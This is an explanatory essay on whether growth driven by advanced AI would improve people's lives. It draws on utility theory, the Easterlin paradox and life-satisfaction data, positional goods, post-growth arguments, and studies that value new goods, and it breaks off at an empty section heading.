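# Economic growth from advanced AI and how much it would improve people's lives

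## Economic growth, living standards and welfare

Economic growth is the increase over time in what an economy produces. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half. Many AI developers and some economists expect advanced AI to raise growth well above that rate by automating work and speeding up research, and they usually expect people's lives to improve in step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the gains to quality of life from faster science and higher productivity "will be enormous". *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) lists accelerating the economy as one of OpenAI's three main goals. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says he thinks sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year may be possible.

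Even if advanced AI brings rapid growth, it might not improve life much for people who already live in rich countries. Someone with enough food, a warm home and a car gets less from another thousand dollars than a poor person would, and less again from the thousand after that, so an economy could grow tenfold and leave its citizens only somewhat better off. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones found that under assumptions economists use routinely "even infinite consumption generates relatively small gains". He makes an exception for technologies that lengthen life, and *When GDP Misleads* (2026), which he wrote with Philip Trammell, an economist at the research organization Epoch AI, extends the exception to new kinds of goods. Still, anyone who predicts better lives on the basis of a growth forecast needs to address this argument.

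### Output, consumption and welfare

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. Real GDP per person, the usual measure of living standards, is GDP divided by population and adjusted for price changes. In the United States, it has risen from less than $2,500 in 1776 to about $70,000 at comparable prices, according to *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, an essay by James Pethokoukis in his newsletter Faster, Please!

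An economy makes thousands of unlike things, and statisticians need some way to add them up. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, lays out the method for consumption goods. Take the growth rate of each good's quantity, then average these rates, weighting each one by the good's share of total spending:

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + σₙgₙ

Here gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i and σᵢ is its share of spending. Suppose households spend a tenth of their money on restaurant meals. If they then buy 5% more of those meals and the same amount of everything else, real consumption grows by 0.5%. Even rapid growth in a good adds very little if households spend hardly anything on it.

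Consumption is the goods and services people use. Jones puts average consumption in the United States at around $40,000 per person per year. Leaving aside government and foreign trade, real GDP is consumption plus investment. During an AI boom, GDP may therefore grow quickly for years before households consume much more, if the extra output goes into data centers and chip factories.

Welfare is how well people's lives go. Economists represent it by a number, utility, which depends only on consumption in simple models and also on health, leisure and other things in richer ones. Jones and Peter Klenow built a measure of the richer kind from data on consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality. Their comparison of France and the United States in *Growth and well-being*, on the site Microeconomic Insights, shows why it is useful to distinguish GDP, consumption and welfare. In 2007 France had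 67% of American GDP per person and only 60% of American consumption per person, but it did better on other indicators, including life expectancy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that even consumption, utility and survival together leave much of a good life unspecified.

GDP counts goods at their price, so it leaves out any value they have to buyers above that price. Suppose a household would pay up to $3,000 for a refrigerator that sells for $800. The $2,200 difference is called consumer surplus. The Hoover Institution's *Beyond GDP* starts from the textbook diagram, in which GDP is price times quantity and the surplus is the triangle above the price line and under the demand curve. If refrigerators get cheaper, the surplus grows even if spending on them shrinks. When a product is free, its whole value to users is surplus. GDP also leaves out unpaid work, so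 the cook's labor counts when a restaurant makes a meal but not when a family makes the same meal at home.

### What growth rates mean

Because growth compounds, an economy that grows at rate g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Multiple after 10 years | Multiple after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
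| 7% | 10 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 | 17 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 | 237 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 | 2,620 |

The 2% row is close to the American record. GDP per person in the United States is about 18 times its 1870 level. When Jones (2026), in his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, plots average income on a scale where each step up is a doubling, the data lie close to a straight line. Income fell below that line in the Great Depression and then returned to it. Timothy Taylor, who edits the journal that published Jones's article of the same name, stresses how much was invented over this period. In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), on his blog Conversable Economist, he quotes Jones's list, which includes electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. None of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate.

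Growth of 7% also has precedents. Harford (2025) notes in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that China, Japan and South Korea sustained it for long stretches while catching up with richer countries. It would be new for the richest economies, though. At that pace, people who become parents at 30 could expect their children to be about eight times richer than they were at the same age. For 20% growth, Harford gives a factor of 500, which comes from rounding to three doublings a decade. Exact compounding gives the 237 in the table.

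Tom Davidson, in work for the foundation Open Philanthropy, defines "explosive growth" as growth of 30% a year in world output. World output now doubles every 20 to 30 years. Under explosive growth it would double every two or three years, so a decade's worth of improvement in housing, medical care and computers would arrive in one year.

### What an extra dollar is worth

Marginal utility is the extra welfare a person gets from a little more consumption. Nearly everyone agrees that it falls as people get richer, and the disagreement is about how fast. Economists usually describe the fall with a formula that has the forbidding name of constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

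u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

In both lines c is a person's consumption and log is the natural logarithm. The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death, which economists by convention assign a utility of zero. It cancels out of differences in utility, but percentage changes in utility depend on it. Marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, is the slope of the function, u′(c) = c^(−γ), so the higher the curvature γ, the faster it falls as consumption rises. The name comes from the study of gambling. A person with this utility function who would refuse a bet on a tenth of her consumption when poor would refuse the same proportional bet when rich.

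When consumption rises tenfold, from $40,000 to $400,000 a year, an extra dollar becomes worth a tenth as much as before if γ = 1, and a hundredth as much if γ = 2. Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries. An extra dollar is therefore worth about 50 times as much there as in the United States if γ = 1, and about 2,500 times as much if γ = 2.

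The choice of utility function can reverse a practical conclusion. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) includes a study of how to spend a fixed budget on cash transfers to poor households. Enlarging the program was the better use of money under a cruder objective. But under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility, which the paper describes as the standard choice in development economics, it was better to spend on data that identify the very poorest, because CRRA gives them extra weight.

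With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, whether it takes a person from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $40,000 to $80,000. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much utility as the one before, so utility approaches a ceiling however much consumption grows.

Economists usually estimate how growth affects welfare by measuring the growth of real consumption and applying a utility function to it. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell uses a logarithmic function, log(c/1000), which sets utility to zero at consumption of $1,000 a year, around the global poverty line. (The VSL, or value of a statistical life, is the price people implicitly put on small changes in their risk of death.) By this measure, a year of American life in 2024 had 1.89 times the utility of a year in 1940. Trammell considers this a generous estimate of the gains from growth, since economists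 typically assume that marginal utility falls faster than a logarithmic function implies.

Under the same utility function, a person who starts at $40,000 and has 10% annual growth from AI for 30 years ends up with 17 times the consumption and about 78% more utility. Thirty years of ordinary 2% growth would raise her utility by about 16%. This result gives both camps some support. A 78% gain in one generation is very large by historical standards, nearly as large as the method's estimate for the whole period since 1940, but it is far smaller than the seventeenfold rise in consumption. The percentage also depends heavily on the consumption level at which utility is set to zero. If that level is $5,000 instead of $1,000, the same growth more than doubles her utility.

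### Three questions that often get mixed up

How fast output will grow depends on technology and bottlenecks, not directly on human happiness. Forecasts differ widely. Harford compares the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI might add about 0.1 percentage points a year over the next few years with Epoch AI's suggestion that growth could exceed 20% a year once certain conditions hold.

Even the higher growth figure might improve people's lives only a little, because the value of a given rise in consumption depends on γ, on how rich people already are, and on who gets the money. The economist Alex Imas points out in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that the way AI redistributes income could badly harm welfare even while the economy keeps growing. GDP per person would not show this harm, because moving a dollar from a poor household to a rich one leaves the average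 unchanged but lowers total utility at any positive γ.

Besides more consumption of the same things, growth brings cures, cleaner energy and products nobody has yet thought of. These may arrive with or without fast measured growth. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei listed the uses of AI that excited him most, with physical health first and mental health second. Taylor expects AI to have only modest effects on total growth for a decade or two, but thinks its health gains could matter more for human well-being than anything it does to GDP. A person can therefore consistently expect slow growth and large benefits, or fast growth and small benefits.

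The usual evidence on γ cannot settle this last question. Economists infer curvature from how people take financial risks, but Trammell objects that this method can measure only how fast extra spending loses value given the goods on sale at the time, not how much better off people became when the available goods changed. He argues that a person with unlimited quantities of everything available in London in 1500 might well be worse off than someone with a sufficiently large but finite supply of what London offers today.

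Trammell thinks people have weak grounds for assuming that, of two possible futures, the one with faster GDP growth is better. They naturally assume this because countries with high GDP per person are nearly always better to live in than those with low GDP per person, and richer decades are usually better than poorer ones in the same country. But real growth is a spending-weighted average of the growth in each good's output, so a new good whose output rises more slowly than the average can lower measured growth while making everyone better off. Given two possible versions of 2046, he writes, people should often hope for the one in which GDP grew more slowly.

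## From 1930: do rich countries still gain from getting richer?

The idea that rich countries might one day have enough is nearly a century old. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), published as the Great Depression was setting in, the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that by 2030 the standard of living in "progressive countries", roughly Western Europe and the United States, would be between four and eight times as high as in 1930. That takes growth of only 1.4 to 2.1% a year, though the prediction sounded wild at the time.

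Keynes then divided human needs into two kinds. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbors have, and he thought growth would satisfy these fairly soon, after which people would rather put their energies into something other than earning. Relative needs are needs to stand above other people, and he thought these "may indeed be insatiable" because the bar rises with everyone's income. He concluded that scarcity would not be "the permanent problem of the human race", provided there were no big wars and no big rise in population. He expected people to still want a little work to feel content, so he suggested sharing out what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

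The income half of the forecast came true early. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later*, judges that the rich countries had already reached or passed Keynes's range. Working hours also kept falling, but slowly, and the normal week is still far longer than fifteen hours. In Keynes's defense, Bibow notes that weekly hours understate the decline, since people now study longer, take longer vacations and spend many more years in retirement. He adds that Keynes described a gradual process "for many ages to come" rather than setting a firm date for the fifteen-hour week.

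One explanation for why people didn't take more of their gains as free time is that most of them did not get the gains. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that the well-off received most of the gains from productivity growth after the 1980s, which is also when hours stopped falling. Bibow points to the leisure industry, arguing that people spend money on their free time and so work to pay for it. He also notes that leading Western European countries are about as productive per hour as the United States, but Americans work considerably more and so have higher GDP per person. Americans do not seem happier for it, and the Nordic countries rank well ahead of them in happiness.

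People may also have kept working because new things to buy kept appearing, which Keynes barely considered. If so, their long hours are evidence that even rich people gain something from extra consumption. But if people were mostly competing with one another, the hours aren't evidence of this, because each person can have good reason to work more even if no one ends up better off when everyone does. Keynes had no data to tell these cases apart.

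### Easterlin's paradox

Richard Easterlin was the first economist to look for such data. *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (Easterlin 1974) collected surveys from nineteen countries. In some, interviewers asked people whether they were very happy, fairly happy or not very happy. In others, they used a method devised by Hadley Cantril, asking people to imagine the best and worst lives possible for them and then place their present life on a ladder from 0 to 10.

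Within each country, richer people were happier. In Cantril's data, the high-status group rated their lives almost 2 points above the low-status group on average. Differences between countries were much less clear. West Germany had about fourteen times Nigeria's income per person, yet West Germans averaged 5.3 on the ladder and Nigerians 4.8. Ten of the fourteen countries averaged within about half a point of the middle of the scale.

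Easterlin had a time series for only one country, the United States. The share of Americans who called themselves "very happy" rose from 39% in 1946 to 53% in 1957, then fell to 43% in 1970, about where it had been in 1947, even though incomes had grown a great deal in between. Moses Abramovitz, the economist in whose honor Easterlin wrote the paper, named this puzzle the Easterlin paradox in 1979, according to *Richard A. Easterlin* (O'Connor, 2026), a memoir by Easterlin's co-author.

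Easterlin's preferred explanation was that people judge their income against other people's. In the simplest version, a person's utility is

u = c / c̄

where c is her own consumption and c̄ is the average in her country. If she alone gets a raise, u goes up. If everyone's consumption doubles, the top and bottom of the fraction double together and u stays where it was. On this formula a tenfold rise in everybody's consumption thanks to AI would be worth precisely nothing. Easterlin thought the formula too simple, since people compare themselves more with their peers than with the whole nation. He also mentioned other possibilities, such as pollution and congestion eating up the gains. But he believed that something like a national "consumption norm" existed and that it rose with income.

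### Positional goods

Two years later the economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), gave a different reason why growth might disappoint. He argued that some goods are positional, meaning that their value to one person depends on how many other people have them. Examples are a quiet beach, a senior job and a degree that impresses employers. When a country gets richer, more people can afford to compete for these goods, but the supply doesn't grow. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. People bid up the price of houses near the park, and they study for extra years to qualify for jobs that their parents got with less schooling.

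Hirsch's argument applies even to people who feel no envy. In Easterlin's formula people lose because they feel poorer than their neighbors, but someone who has never compared herself with anybody still loses when her quiet beach fills up. The argument also holds however much technology improves. If AI made every manufactured good nearly free, there would still be a limited number of apartments overlooking Central Park, and the same number of people would live in them.

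Positional competition can absorb only part of what growth provides, because a cancer treatment or a warm house works just as well when everyone has one. That part may grow as people get richer and spend more on homes in desirable areas and on schools. Surveys of life satisfaction give indirect evidence of how much of rich people's spending is positional. If most extra spending in rich countries went into this competition, life satisfaction there should stop rising with national income.

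### Is there a point of satiation?

For a long time, many researchers thought more money stopped making people happier once a country's income passed a threshold, which they put somewhere between $8,000 and $25,000 per person. But *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2008), which drew on far more data than Easterlin had in 1974, reported that happiness rose with economic growth and that absolute income mattered more than income relative to other people's.

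*Subjective Well-Being and Income* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2013) is their later and more telling test of the threshold. It used Gallup polls from 155 countries, home to more than 95% of the world's people. Plotted against the logarithm of GDP per person, countries' average life satisfaction fell close to a straight line. The line was steeper among rich countries, with a slope of 0.67 above $15,000 a head and 0.25 below. A second question, about satisfaction "with your life as a whole", gave slopes of 0.72 and 0.36. Estimates from other surveys, some covering few countries, were much less precise, but very few suggested any flattening among rich countries.

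These slopes are in standard deviations, each roughly 2 points on the 0 to 10 ladder. Doubling income raises its natural logarithm by 0.69. The overall slope in the 155 countries was 0.33, so a doubling of GDP per person goes with a rise of 0.33 × 0.69 × 2, or a little under half a point. Among the rich countries alone, the same calculation gives about 0.9 points. An extra dollar still does less for the rich than for the poor, as with logarithmic utility.

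Well-being rises with income by a similar amount within countries. Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2010), in *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth*, found slopes of 0.22 to 0.28, or 0.3 to 0.4 points for a doubling of household income. They took the similarity between the slopes within and between countries as evidence against Easterlin, because the slope within countries should be much steeper if people cared only about their position relative to their compatriots.

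Still, comparing countries cannot show whether higher incomes make people more satisfied. Rich countries also tend to have honest courts, good hospitals and unemployment insurance, and any of these could make people satisfied. Easterlin's side argues that the countries of northwestern Europe that industrialized first were also the first to build safety nets, so happiness and GDP ended up high in the same places without one producing the other. The debate since 2008 has therefore mostly been about how satisfaction changes within a country as it gets richer.

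### What happens as countries grow

Sacks and colleagues followed dozens of countries over two decades or more and found that life satisfaction typically rose as their economies grew, at about the rate one would expect from comparisons between countries, though they acknowledged that these estimates were less precise. Easterlin never accepted them, and replied in *Paradox Lost?* that his critics had confused short-term booms with long-term trends. Happiness falls in a recession and comes back in the recovery, so a survey series that begins at the bottom of a slump will show income and happiness rising together, even if later booms take happiness no higher than it was before the slump.

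The former communist countries are the main example. Their economies collapsed around 1990, happiness probably collapsed too, and in several of them regular surveys began only afterwards. *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2020) therefore defines the paradox by long-run trends: richer people and countries are happier at any given time, but long-term growth in happiness has no significant relation to long-term growth in income.

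O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, updates the case with data on up to 123 countries. His strongest counterexamples to the opposing view are poor countries, where a logarithmic relationship predicts the largest gains per dollar. Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while average life satisfaction fell. Satisfaction stagnated in India during similarly fast growth. Across 71 less-developed countries, the link between growth and happiness was weaker than in developed ones, and it was not statistically significant in either group.

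Other researchers interpret long-run data differently. In *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019*, Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven examined 118 time series from 48 countries, each covering at least twenty years, and found a considerable correlation between growth and happiness. O'Connor has objected to earlier work by Veenhoven, arguing that correlating growth and happiness within one country at a time mostly captures short-run movements. The Happier Lives Institute's *Will faster economic growth make us happier?* sides with Easterlin, "despite doubts".

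The largest relationship between growth and happiness that O'Connor and Easterlin estimated is steeper than the slope Stevenson and Wolfers found across the whole world. O'Connor's paper calls the effect negligible because, even at that estimate, a country would need an extra percentage point of growth every year for about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. But that much extra growth would make the country about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise be, which is 1.4 doublings. A one-point gain over 1.4 doublings is about 0.7 points per doubling.

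At its upper end, the Easterlin evidence therefore agrees with that of his critics, though the two sides describe the same slope in opposite terms. Vadim Albinsky of Founders Pledge, an organization that advises donors, argued similarly in his re-analysis of Easterlin's data that an effect can be too noisy to be statistically significant and still be big enough to matter. That is fair, but it doesn't fully support the optimists, because O'Connor's figure is the largest of several estimates and the others leave room for an effect close to zero. Happiness trends vary so much between countries for other reasons that a few decades of data can hardly distinguish half a point per doubling from nothing.

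The United States is the hardest case for optimists about growth. Its GDP per person grew by more than half between the early 1990s and 2020, which should have added about 0.3 points to life satisfaction. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, reports that the share of Americans calling themselves "very happy" fell over this period and the share "not too happy" grew. She blames this in particular on income gains going disproportionately to people at the top, for whom an extra dollar does least, and on Americans becoming lonelier, with time spent with friends falling from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020. Both explanations are plausible, but they imply that ordinary growth affects satisfaction so little that other social changes can outweigh it for thirty years.

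### Feeling good and judging life to be good

Part of the disagreement about money and happiness comes from using "happiness" to mean both how people judge their lives and how they feel from day to day. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton separated the two in a 2010 study of more than 450,000 survey responses from Americans. People's ratings of their lives, on Cantril's ladder, kept rising with the logarithm of income across the whole range of the data. Their feelings on the previous day, such as enjoyment, worry and sadness, improved only up to a household income of about $75,000. The popular belief that money stops buying happiness at $75,000 comes from this second result.

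Matthew Killingsworth challenged the plateau in 2021. A smartphone app he built asked people at random moments how they felt right then, and collected about 1.7 million reports from some 33,000 employed American adults. Feelings kept improving with income well above $80,000 a year, at the same rate as below it.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked out their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. They concluded in 2023 that the plateau was real, but only for roughly the least happy fifth of people, whose happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. For everyone else happiness kept rising, and among the happiest people it rose faster at high incomes. Kahneman's original survey had missed this because its questions distinguished degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness.

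Happiness rose with income in the joint analysis, but the effect was small. The median person in a household with $250,000 a year was about 5 points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the median person in a household with $15,000, a gap of four doublings of income. On a scale of 0 to 10, each doubling added about 0.12 points to how people felt, perhaps a quarter of what it adds to how they judge their lives.

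### Evidence from giving people money

All the slopes so far might overstate the effect of income, because being cheerful and healthy may help people earn more. The cleanest way to avoid this problem is to study people who got money by chance.

Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and compared players who had equal chances of winning but won different amounts. Those who won more were more satisfied with their lives, and the gain showed no sign of fading after more than a decade, which counts against the idea that people get used to money. The gain was modest, about 0.04 standard deviations for every $100,000, and the effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

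To compare this with the survey slopes, suppose a winner spreads $100,000 over 20 years. That is $5,000 a year, a 10% raise for a household on $50,000. A 10% raise is about a seventh of a doubling, so a doubling would be worth roughly 0.27 standard deviations, or half a point on the ladder. If the household spent the money in five years instead, the estimate would be much smaller. Still, the estimate from chance winnings is in the same range as those from the surveys, which is reassuring.

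An American trial found smaller gains. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others got $50 a month. The larger payments came to about 40% of the average recipient's household income. Stress and mental distress fell noticeably in the first year, but the improvement was gone by the second, and the researchers could rule out even very small lasting gains in mental health. They found no improvement in physical health either.

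The two results conflict less than they seem to. The American team measured health and distress, and mental health barely changed in Sweden either. The lottery money did improve people's overall judgment of their lives, mostly by making them more satisfied with their finances. The Swedish prizes were also permanent, while the American recipients knew their payments would stop after three years, and they lived through the pandemic and a burst of inflation during that time.

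| Evidence | What differs | Points per doubling of income, 0 to 10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Wolfers, 155 countries | GDP per person between countries | 0.5 |
| The same, countries above $15,000 | GDP per person between rich countries | 0.9 |
| Sacks and colleagues | Household income within countries | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Easterlin and O'Connor, largest estimate | Long-run growth over time | 0.7 |
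| Swedish lottery winners | Chance wealth, spread over 20 years | 0.5 |
| Kahneman, Killingsworth and Mellers | Household income; feelings, not life evaluation | 0.1 |

Half a point per doubling of income seems a fair central estimate of the effect on how people judge their lives, provided that the long-run effect of growth isn't zero. Lottery studies can't settle whether it is, because a winner becomes richer relative to her neighbors as well as in absolute terms, and nobody can run an experiment in which the whole country wins. If people care a great deal about how their incomes compare with others', the lottery figure overstates what general growth would do. But growth also pays for things that a cash prize can't buy, such as clean air and drugs that don't yet exist.

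Half a point is not trivial, since ordinary growth of 2% a year would take about 35 years to add it. Thirty years of 10% growth would double income a little over four times and raise a country's average from 7 to nearly 9, which no country has ever reached.

### A scale that ends at 10

The same arithmetic breaks down if it is extended a little further. Growth of 20% a year for 30 years is nearly eight doublings, which would raise the average from 7 to about 10.6 on a scale that ends at 10. Either each doubling must eventually add less, or people must change what they mean by the numbers.

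There is good reason to think that people's standards rise as they get richer. In Cantril's question, the top of the ladder is the best life the respondent can imagine. An office worker in 1926 who put herself at 7 was not imagining antibiotics, cheap flights or smartphones. Her great-granddaughter, who takes these for granted and can imagine much more, might also answer 7, yet refuse to trade places with her. Easterlin described these rising standards in 1974 and took them to mean that growth fails to make people better off. But the same facts are also consistent with people's lives improving while their standards rose.

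Average happiness sometimes changes permanently, which is one clue to which of these readings is right. O'Connor points out that most countries had positive trends over long periods, and he credits full employment and safety nets for much of the difference between countries. Surveys would show no such trends if people always reset their standards, so this weakens the argument that surveys can never register progress. But people may reset their standards for income and gadgets while still noticing whether they have a job, in which case surveys would understate the benefits of growth in particular.

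Nigerians and Danes rate their lives differently in modern polls, which suggests that people don't judge their lives only by the standards of their own country. Perhaps people everywhere now picture roughly the same good life, which they see on their phones, and that picture improves as the richest countries advance. Poor countries would then score low and rich ones high in any given year. Growth in the richest countries would raise both their living conditions and the standard people judge them by, so their scores would change little. That pattern fits both Stevenson's data and Easterlin's. It would also mean that the surveys cannot measure what the richest countries gain from growth.

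A smaller technical problem is that the steps may not be equal. As Sacks and colleagues acknowledge, going from 9 to 10 may take a far larger improvement than going from 5 to 6. O'Connor also worries that picturing a ladder makes people think about power and wealth, which would exaggerate the role of income. But Stevenson and Wolfers found an even steeper slope with the question that doesn't mention a ladder, so this probably doesn't explain their result.

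Life satisfaction surveys are better evidence that more income still matters to people in rich countries now than they are of how much it would matter at ten times today's income. If life satisfaction were the same as utility, its straight-line relationship with log income would correspond to γ = 1, and the steeper slope among rich countries to a lower γ, with no sign of an upper limit on utility. But that inference relies on two unsafe assumptions: that each step on the survey scale represents the same change in utility, and that people's standards for rating their lives stay fixed.

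### Enough

Post-growth economists think that rich countries should stop aiming for growth. Five of them apply this idea to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026). They give three reasons for wealthy nations to abandon GDP as a goal: economic activity remains tightly tied to energy and material use, extra income does little for well-being once people's needs are met, and growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway. They think explosive growth would be a disaster for the environment, because gains in efficiency tend to lead people to produce and consume more rather than use less energy and material.

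O'Neill and colleagues want economies to aim at sufficiency instead of maximizing one quantity. A society would try to bring everyone above minimum standards in areas such as health, education and housing, while keeping environmental damage within limits. They propose caps on resource use, shorter working hours, a job guarantee and limits on very high incomes. They also recommend "collective self-limitation", in which communities decide democratically how much is enough. Their proposal resembles Keynes's essay, except that Keynes expected people to lose interest in having more once they had plenty, and O'Neill and colleagues propose to help them do so.

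The weak part of the case is the claim about well-being. Stevenson and Wolfers looked for an income beyond which more money stops mattering and did not find one. Easterlin's followers don't believe in such a threshold either. O'Connor lists it among the common misconceptions about the paradox, because in his data growth does no more for happiness in poor countries than in rich ones. Anyone who relies on Easterlin to show that Denmark should stop growing has to accept the same conclusion for Nigeria, and almost nobody in the post-growth camp does. They defend growth in poor countries because it brings food, schools and medicine, however people there rate their lives in surveys. It is hard to count such benefits for poor countries and exclude them for rich ones, where many people still die of diseases that medicine can't cure.

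The environmental argument against growth is stronger, and it does not depend on surveys. But it is an argument against pollution and the use of scarce materials, which a government can tax or cap directly. Better software or a better drug can add to GDP with few extra materials. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that such gains can offset the extra pollution and material use of a fast-growing economy, and that doubt would be serious if growth reached 20 or 30% a year. Even then, caps would allow any growth that fits within them.

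Ending growth could itself make people less happy. O'Connor accepts that happiness falls in recessions, and people seem to mind losing income more than they enjoy gaining it. A job guarantee might ease the transition, but no rich country has tried to stop growing on purpose.

Finally, average life satisfaction counts only people who are alive to answer. If everyone in a country lived ten years longer and kept answering 7, the average would not change, though most of them would value the extra years. O'Connor replies that life expectancy rose because sanitation and medical knowledge spread, and that this did not depend on GDP. If he is right, a rich country that wants longer lives should pay for medical research directly instead of relying on general growth.

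## From the 1990s: new goods and the benefits nobody forecast

Surveys of life satisfaction compare people who live at about the same time and can buy roughly the same things. Over a century, growth also brings new things to buy, and many economists think most of its value comes from them. Their favorite example is the banker Nathan Rothschild, who led his brothers to the top of the financial world, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Nathan Mayer Rothschild*. He was perhaps the richest man alive when he went to Frankfurt in 1836 for his son's wedding, and he died there at 58 from an infected abscess, according to All About Royal Families (2017), a history blog. Antibiotics that now cost a few dollars would probably have saved him, but his whole fortune could not have bought them, because penicillin came into general use only in the 1940s.

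A historian who used price indexes to convert Rothschild's spending into today's dollars would conclude that he lived better than nearly everyone alive now. That conclusion leaves out that his doctors couldn't cure infections, which mattered to him a great deal. Still, his story supports a narrower claim than people often draw from it. His doctors knew they wanted a cure, without knowing what it would be or when it would come, whereas nobody in 1836 wanted a search engine. People can likewise already name a cure for Alzheimer's disease as a possible benefit of AI and try to value it. The argument from unforeseen benefits is about the additional benefits that nobody can yet name.

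### The price of light

The Yale economist William Nordhaus showed how badly price statistics can mismeasure the effects of new technology in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). A conventional price index follows the prices of candles, then kerosene, then electricity, even though people buy them for the light. If a new lamp costs more to run but gives ten times as much light, an index of fuel and lamp prices may show no improvement. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* makes the same point about travel, where it would be odd to record that the cost of a journey had doubled because passengers paid double to fly instead of sail.

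Nordhaus therefore priced the light itself. His unit was 1,000 lumen-hours, which is what one candle gives off in about 77 hours. For each way of lighting a room since the campfire, he worked out how much light people got from a given amount of fuel, and he tested wood fires and a Roman oil lamp himself with a light meter. He then multiplied the fuel needed for 1,000 lumen-hours by its price and divided by the hourly wage. The answer is the time an ordinary person had to work to pay for the light. Human Progress, a website about long-run trends in living standards, reports these results:

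| Date | Work needed for 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|
| Stone Age | 58 hours |
| 1800 | 5.4 hours |
| 1900 | 0.22 hours (13 minutes) |
| 1992 | 0.00012 hours (0.4 seconds) |

An hour's work bought about 45,000 times as much light in 1992 as in 1800. Better lamps account for a factor of about 900, based on figures in a summary from AIER, an American economic research institute. The remaining factor of 50 comes from wages rising faster than fuel prices. Nordhaus estimated that conventional price indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of roughly 1,000.

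If households always spend 1% of their budget on light, the spending-weighted formula for real growth implies that a 45,000-fold gain in light per hour of work raises real income by a factor of 45,000^0.01, or about 1.11. An economy growing at 2% a year gains roughly that much in five or six years. The calculation leaves out what people did with the light, such as working night shifts and reading after dark, but it shows why a huge fall in one price can produce a fairly modest gain in welfare. Light is also unusually easy to compare over time, since a lumen was the same thing in 1800 as in 1992.

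### Valuing a good that used not to exist

Nordhaus could start from a price for light in 1800, but a wholly new good has no earlier price. In 1940 the British economist John Hicks suggested treating the good as if it had always been on sale, at a price just high enough that nobody bought any. Economists call this the virtual price or reservation price. The good's arrival then looks like a price cut from that level to the price in the shops, which economists already had methods for valuing.

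Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, applied this to Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal that General Mills launched in 1989. He chose it because it looked like a hard case, since shops already sold plain and Honey-Nut Cheerios and shoppers might have gained almost nothing from one more kind. He estimated a demand curve from sales data, extended it up to the price at which demand would vanish, and calculated how much extra income consumers would have needed at that price to be as well off as they were with the cereal on sale.

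The virtual price was about twice the shop price. If the demand curve is a straight line, the consumer surplus is a triangle worth half of what buyers spend, so every $100 spent on the new cereal gave buyers about $50 of value beyond what they paid. Hausman concluded that the official price index for cereal was perhaps 25% too high because it ignored new brands. His estimate fell to about 20% once he allowed for General Mills using the launch to raise prices on its other cereals.

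The benefit of a new product is hard to estimate because it depends on how much people would buy at prices higher than any shop has charged. Diewert and Feenstra (2019), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, compared two standard formulas on the same frozen juice data. The formula that implies some people would buy a little of any product at any price gave gains about five times as large as the other.

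The choice of formula matters most for the most important goods. *Measuring the Welfare Gain from Personal Computers* (Greenwood and Kopecky, 2007) used a version of the CRRA function that allows a person to do without the new good if it costs too much. The quality-adjusted price of computers fell by a factor of about 700 after 1977, yet computers made up only 0.6% of consumer spending in 2004. The paper estimated the welfare gain at 2 to 3% of all consumption, several times what people were spending on computers.

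In their model, someone with electricity could lose 92% of her income and still be no worse off than if nobody had ever developed it. They also found that no amount of extra income would make up for having no electricity because, as in Rothschild's sickroom, utility without the good has a ceiling below the level the good would have given. The 92% comes from extending a formula to prices at which almost nobody buys electricity, so it is better evidence that the gain was enormous than of its exact size. Trammell and Jones later modeled whether new goods can keep raising welfare in this way.

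### Goods that never arrive

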